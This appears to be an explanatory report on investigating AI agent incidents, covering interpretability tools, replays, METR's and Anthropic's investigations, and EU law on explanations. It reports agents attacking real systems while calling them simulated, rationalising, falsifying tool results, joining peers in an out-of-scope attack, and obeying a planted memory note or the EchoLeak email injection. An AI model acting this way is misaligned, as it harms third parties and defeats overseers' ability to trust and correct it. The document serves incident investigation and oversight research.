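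The scaling makes the added activation as large as the one already there. The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were questions about a system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to give the words just before or after the recorded activations.

They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. Other models followed a hidden instruction in their prompt. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

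Asking a specific question is convenient, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles too, and found that simply rewording the questions raised or lowered scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises another problem, which is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. If the shop asks whether the waiver note persuaded the refund agent, the oracle could recover the note's wording and reason from it as any reader would. The shop should therefore give the same question to a model that has only the transcript, because if that model does equally well, the activations have added nothing.

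### What the tools found in Anthropic's incidents

Mythos 5 kept calling its environment simulated while it attacked real systems. Anthropic used the template lens and natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model's activations didn't match its words. Anthropic also examined the internal research model that had broken into an outside organisation's system.

| Text examined | Signal | How often | Comparison |
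|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's sentences calling the environment simulated | raised scores for words like "probably" and "perhaps" | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched controls |
| Mythos 5's actions where it referred to a simulation | an explanation indicating "this is real" | 44 of 234 (19%) | none given |
| Mythos 5's follow-up answers that its actions were harmless | explanations describing rationalisation | 103 of 2,430 (4%) | none given |
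| The internal model's answers that it wouldn't attack a real target, followed by more work on the task | explanations describing rationalisation | 10 of 210 (5%) | no reliable signal in answers where it chose to stop |

The difference in the first result is small. If the controls show the normal rate, about 70% of the raised scores would have occurred anyway. The template for "probably" also responds whenever "probably" would be a natural next word, which is likely in a sentence about whether something is simulated. The score could therefore rise without the model having any particular doubt. The controls rule this out only if their sentences were similar enough to the ones being tested.

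The second result looks more striking, because the surrounding text didn't contain the word "real" or question whether the environment was simulated. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page from Stripe, a payment company, while the autoencoder's explanation described a real Stripe page. But "real" could also mean that the page had loaded properly instead of returning an error. Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise could provide a useful baseline. If the same signal appeared at about a fifth of the actions there, the 44 cases would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

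Anthropic ran the autoencoder five times on each answer and counted a rationalisation signal as stable if at least three runs found signs of it at ten or more tokens. This filters out chance variation between runs, but not a mistake that the autoencoder makes every time. One explanation described Mythos 5 as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may be an innocent description of the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards. If the autoencoder describes 4% of ordinary arguments this way, that would account for all 103 answers.

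The internal model's results include a useful control, but it may have been small. The model went on with the task in all but 15 of the answers in which it said it wouldn't attack a real target. If those 15 were the control, there would be about a 50% chance of finding no signals in them even if the true signal rate were 5%.

In the internal model's original transcript, Anthropic found a consistent sign of rationalisation at only one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Anthropic found no other indication with these tools that the model was hiding doubts. It calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems about right, and the fresh instances' readings of the evidence and the edited replays are much stronger grounds for distrusting what Mythos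 5 wrote.

### Explanations that need checking

The verbaliser is a language model, so it can confabulate just as the agent can. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the explanation correctly identified the text's subject as Korean historical records but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that wasn't in the text. In general, claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

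More training doesn't necessarily fix this, so an investigator can't assume that the autoencoder with the most training is the most trustworthy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and found that with more training, explanations became better at predicting a model's behaviour but also gained unsupported details. They limited the growth in these details by changing the training signal. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders can reveal that a model was misled by a hint or silently made something up. All their measures improved early in training, but some later got worse.

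Readers can check an explanation's claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such reference for a claim like "the model suspects the target is real." One possible test is to delete the claim from the explanation and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

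*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests claims by reversing them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. It audits 1,517 claims from a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and describes a case in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim. This can happen if the reconstructor has learned that a certain wrong phrase tends to accompany a certain kind of activation, so that the phrase helps identify the activation even though it is false.

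*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) questions whether reconstruction should be used as a criterion at all, and also looks at what happens when people pass the output on. This second concern matters in practice to investigators, because a reader of an incident report could easily mistake a phrase pasted from an explanation, such as "the network is real", for something the agent wrote.

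#### Checking against a second method

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the tool had been set up to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

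They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much individual internal features contributed to an output. The graphs also indicated that Opus had computed the answer in advance and that this answer had outweighed the tool's result. This gives the main explanation much better support, but it doesn't confirm the part about deception.

When analyzing the incidents, Anthropic treats agreement between the autoencoder and the template lens as meaningful evidence that the model's activations encoded a concept. But both tools read the same activations, so they could both detect a concept that had no effect on what the model did.

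#### Changing the situation

Another test is to change something that should affect the model's view of its situation and see whether the signal changes too. Researchers have done this with models' suspicions that they are being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations of Claude's activations showed such a suspicion in 16% of tests of destructive behaviour during programming, although Claude never wrote it down. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on Claude's website.

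Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The signal became less frequent or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise. This is good evidence that the explanations track something related to the model's suspicion that it's being tested. But the percentages aren't the model's estimate of how likely that is.

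The autoencoder also misses things. In a blackmail test, it found fewer signs of suspicion than Claude openly expressed in its reasoning. This is partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but even the explanations for tokens next to a written suspicion often didn't mention it. So if the autoencoder finds no sign of a thought, that's weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

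### Editing an activation

Even an accurate explanation may describe something that did not influence the action. To test this, researchers can edit the explanation, convert the change back into activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's explanations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations and put both versions through the reconstructor, which gave $\hat h$ and $\hat h_{\text{edit}}$. They then changed the model's activation at a single token in the system prompt:

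$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\hat h_{\text{edit}} - \hat h}{\lVert \hat h_{\text{edit}} - \hat h \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Opus gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random change to the activation. So the explanations had found something that Opus was using to choose its answer.

The method is still unreliable. In another test, the researchers tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", but the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd text. The preference for even numbers was itself fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. If an edit has no effect, the explanation may be wrong, or the edit may have missed the layer or token where the concept matters.

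Anthropic used its tools on the incidents to look for mismatches between activations and text. Even if Mythos 5's activations encoded "this is real", that wouldn't show that the information affected its actions. To test this, an investigator could strengthen that signal, replay the step and see whether the model stops.

### When the shop should use these tools

Building the tools takes a lot of computing, but running them can be the bigger problem.

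| Tool | Preparation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Template lens | a few hundred passages for each word | fast, but only for words on the list |
| Activation oracle | 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, 90 for a 70-billion one | a short answer to each question |
| Natural language autoencoder | about 580 GPU-hours for a 27-billion-parameter model, after the initial training | about 500 tokens for each activation |

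(A GPU-hour is an hour on one specialised AI chip. The table's figures are for high-end chips.)

An autoencoder that explains every token in a 10,000-token transcript generates about 5 million tokens, and five runs take 25 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for anything much longer than that, so investigators have to choose which parts of a long run to examine. The shop might not need to train its own autoencoder, because the researchers have released them for several open models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a ready-made template lens for Qwen3.6-27B, with 13,174 words and phrases.

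These tools are most useful for suggesting what to investigate. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, similarly describes the Jacobian lens, a relative of the template lens, as limited but useful for tasks such as generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour. Anthropic reports that when an AI investigator had to find a model's hidden motive without seeing its training data, access to an autoencoder raised the success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%, so the investigator still failed most of the time.

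The method worked better on an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's explanations showed the model treating one user as a Russian speaker well before it replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples with a translated prompt but an untranslated reply. These examples are much stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the explanations alone.

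For the refund, the tools would probably add little. A good explanation would include both the waiver note and the account record, and the 60 replays tested both more directly, without access to the weights.

The tools would be more useful if the manager suspected a cause that nobody can delete from the context, such as the agent thinking the request was a test. The shop could check whether signs of this appear more often in the explanations from just before the payment than in those for ordinary refunds. If the signs were more common before the late refund, the shop could make the request look more realistic and replay it to see whether the agent still paid.

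## Reporting an answer and how far it can be trusted

After the log search, the follow-up questions and the 60 replays, the manager has to tell the shop's owner what happened. The owner wants one sentence, so the manager might write:

> The agent paid because a customer had planted a false rule in its memory.

This answer claims more than the evidence supports, though it sounds carefully investigated. "Planted" is an accusation against the customer that nobody has shown to be true. "Because" presents the cause of one payment as certain, when the evidence is a difference between two sets of replays. The answer also omits that the agent gave a different reason, which matters to the owner if the shop plans to rely on the agent's explanations in future.

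A longer version can give the basis for each claim:

| Basis | Finding |
|---|---|
| Recorded fact | At 14:02 the agent refunded £480 on a 71-day-old order. The limit is 30 days. The payment company's ledger matches. |
| Traced origin | The agent had read a stored note, "Waive the limit for this customer". It wrote the note 12 days earlier, with the customer's email asking for a waiver in its context. |
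| Agent's statement | Asked why it paid, the agent cited the customer's nine years with the shop. It didn't mention the note. |
| Replay result | It paid in 17 of 20 unedited replays, 3 of 20 without the note and 16 of 20 without the account history. |
| Inference | The note probably made the difference to this payment, and the email probably led to the note. The account history mattered much less, if at all. |
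| Not established | Whether the customer meant to change the agent's rules. |

The owner can see from the labels how to challenge each claim. Anyone can check the amount in the ledger, or test the note's effect by rerunning the replays with a different edit. The agent did cite the nine years, but this is evidence only of what it wrote. The full report should include the exact question, where the manager cut the transcript and the number of samples, because each can change the answer.

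A number in a report may be an inference rather than a recorded fact. For example, METR's figure of at least 20% for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts came from a language model's reading. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. A count like this belongs under "inference", with the definition beside it.

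A conclusion also becomes less certain when it depends on a chain of uncertain claims. Suppose the manager is 90% sure that the email led to the note, and 82% sure that this payment depended on the note. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that the email led to the payment is $0.90 \times 0.82 \approx 74\%$. The manager could test the first link by replaying the earlier session without the email to see whether the agent still writes the waiver.

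It also helps to report the seriousness of a finding separately from its certainty. Anthropic summarised its incidents in a table that rates each model's behaviour from red to green, according to how worrying Anthropic subjectively judged it to be. The colours don't show how strong the evidence was, so a hurried reader could easily think an orange cell that reads "weakly suggests" was based on moderately strong evidence.

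### What an investigator should ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation investigations, which trace a crash through a chain of causes. It divides the causes of an agent's incident into system factors (training, standing instructions, the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly, and the paper uses the term without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

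The refund has a possible cause of each kind: the harness let the agent save a customer's request as a standing rule, the saved note was in the context, and the agent treated it as policy. Sorting the causes this way keeps the shop from fixing only the most obvious one. Deleting the note would fix the problem for this customer, but a refund tool that enforced the 30-day limit would also fix it for later customers.

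To find out which factors applied, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have three kinds of information:

| Information | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | prompts, outside text, reasoning, actions, and the inputs and outputs of the harness's own components |
| System documentation and access | training and evaluation methods, a log of changes to the model and harness, the exact version and settings, and sometimes access to the model itself |
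| Tool information | what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, its state before and after, and any errors |

Companies that keep good activity logs can still forget the other two. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the most useful fact was how much the access token could delete, which a log of the model's words and commands might not include.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, to show what happens without this information. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The public advisories describe the attack but not why it worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or it may have recognised the command as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two failures need different fixes,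 and outsiders can't tell which one occurred.

Much of this information is private, so Ezell and colleagues separate what goes in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators. The report can contain redacted logs, the model's version and a description of the tools. The company should store complete logs for a default period and keep them longer if an investigation starts. Ezell and colleagues suggest a longer default period for agents that can do things like make purchases. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, so a full investigation may be impossible unless the customer kept its own record.

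### Judging someone else's investigation

Most people who read about an incident can't see the private material, but they can still ask how the investigators got their data, whether anyone could have altered it, which model read it, what other explanations they tested, and whether the investigators could run the model that acted. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a useful case because METR disclosed enough to answer all of these questions.

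| Criterion | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the data | about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by two different searches |
| Integrity of the record | small gaps in most transcripts, and some tool results that agents had falsified |
| Independence of the analyst model | GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, and about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on it |
| Alternatives tested | METR compared explanations with the record but couldn't test them on the main model |
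| Ability to run the model | none for the main model |

Coverage depends on how transcripts were selected as well as how many there were. METR began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search favours agents that took part, so it would exaggerate the share that joined in. For METR's last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the message board. METR could then examine 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took off, and found that over 90% quickly joined the attack. This figure is much more reliable, but it covers only agents that had found the board, not all the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

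METR's investigation is weakest in its testing of alternative explanations. Its account of what the agents did rests largely on two records that the investigators could check against each other. Its account of why they did it, which rests on what the agents wrote, is that they knew the attack was out of scope but thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher suggested another possible reason, that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases and might have taken requests on the board as instructions. METR reported this possibility, but investigating it was outside the scope of its work.

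With the model available, the investigators could have replayed the moment when an agent joined. They could have removed the assignments from the board but left the information about the scorer, or kept the assignments but attributed them to a stranger outside the group. If the agents had still joined without assignments, the researcher's explanation would have looked much weaker. METR's report documents the agents' actions well, but without such replays, its account of their motives rests on the agents' statements and inferences from them.

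### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed the terms on 29 July 2026. The plan was for two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data, which brought the total to six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could request more data, which OpenAI supplied several times.

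The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

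OpenAI also set the window, from 26 June to 13 July. According to an OpenAI presentation that METR cites, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. The window therefore excluded some of the evidence most relevant to how the agents started using the boards and how far the compromise eventually went.

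OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could describe the scope and terms, and it stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. One of the noted redactions removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

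#### The complaint that this was too narrow

METR had described a much broader investigation the day before it reached the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough work, it also wanted experiments that remove parts of the training data to see the effect. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts.

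Others objected to how much control OpenAI had. In a letter of 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal accused OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asked whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood Research's access to information (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and that could work with groups such as METR.

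METR defends the investigation partly by its effect on other companies, calling it an excellent precedent. It says the risk of discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It took no payment apart from the free API credits. According to The Decoder, METR had also argued in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

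In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators as well as the company. Cotra concedes that METR didn't publish its prompts or code, but thinks the Hugging Face report got "pretty far" toward this goal, and that a careful reader's interpretation of it is about as good as Cotra's own.

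That is true of many of the report's claims, but a reader can't open the transcripts to look for what the analysis agents missed. Anthropic went further in one respect by publishing the whole Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check whether Anthropic described that run fairly.

The critics are right about the limits, and METR's own account supports most of their complaint. The investigation's narrow terms weaken METR's findings about what the agents did much less than they weaken any conclusion about why the agents did it or whether it would happen again. METR is open about its incentives, which is welcome, but it still has them. An investigator that needs a company's goodwill to get access again has a reason to soften its wording.

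### Wider terms at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. At least some of the models are still running, since Anthropic used them for its own replays, so nothing in principle prevents testing their motives by experiment.

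No result seems to have come out yet. As of 23 November, a list of updates from METR included no report on the Anthropic incidents. The list is incomplete, though, since it omitted the OpenAI report from August.

Anthropic widened METR's access again in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its own risk assessments. The team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space, according to the Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

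Investigators can have good access and still be unable to show readers much of their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example from a different subject, how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

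By contrast, the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact anything, but it made no redactions. A reader should therefore check both what the company was allowed to remove and what it actually removed. Even when everything is published, the reader still depends on the company if the investigators saw only its own report. If they saw a lot but can publish little, the reader has to trust their judgment.

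### What European law requires

None of these arrangements gives anything to a person affected by an agent's decision, but two European Union laws may. The AI Act's rules on logging and explanation apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and in assessing people's creditworthiness. A shop's refunds aren't on the list, so the example here is a lender that uses an agent to decide on loans.

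| Provision of the AI Act | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. |
| Article 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months. |
| Article 26 | The organisation using the system must do the same with the logs under its own control. |
| Article 86 | That organisation must explain, if an affected person asks, what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. |

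The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these provisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. For uses such as lending, they would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal wouldn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but it would postpone the definition of a high-risk system that Article 86 relies on. A lender should check the timetable in force before relying on these dates.

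Article 12 covers events in general and doesn't list prompts, memory notes or reasoning. A trace with the message text switched off could arguably comply and still be useless for explaining a refusal. Some providers also keep data for less than the six-month minimum. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so a lender relying on its provider's copy could find that the text had been deleted.

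The other law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 86 is broader in one way, because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output.

The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer to what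 extent different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

An agent's own account probably can't satisfy this by itself, because the explanation must describe the principles "actually applied", which the agent may misreport. Suppose the lender's agent tells an applicant that it refused the loan because of a short employment history. That explanation is easy to understand. But if the agent would have refused the loan even with a longer history, and approved it with a different postcode, the applicant has learned nothing about the principles it applied and may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. The same problem would arise under Article 86, since a false account of the main elements of a decision is hardly a meaningful explanation.

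The Court's suggestion is close to a replay. The lender could report that the agent refused the application in 18 of 20 replays with the applicant's real income and in 4 of 20 with €300 a month more. It would also have to describe the procedure, including any rules in the agent's instructions and any point at which a person reviewed the result. The agent could draft the letter, as long as somebody checked each claim against the logs and replays before sending it, but the lender would remain responsible for the letter's contents.

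A lender might object that the details are a trade secret. The Court ruled that the company must then give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This works for a formula that the company holds, but it's less clear how it would work for an agent whose provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, because the lender may never have had the full reasoning.
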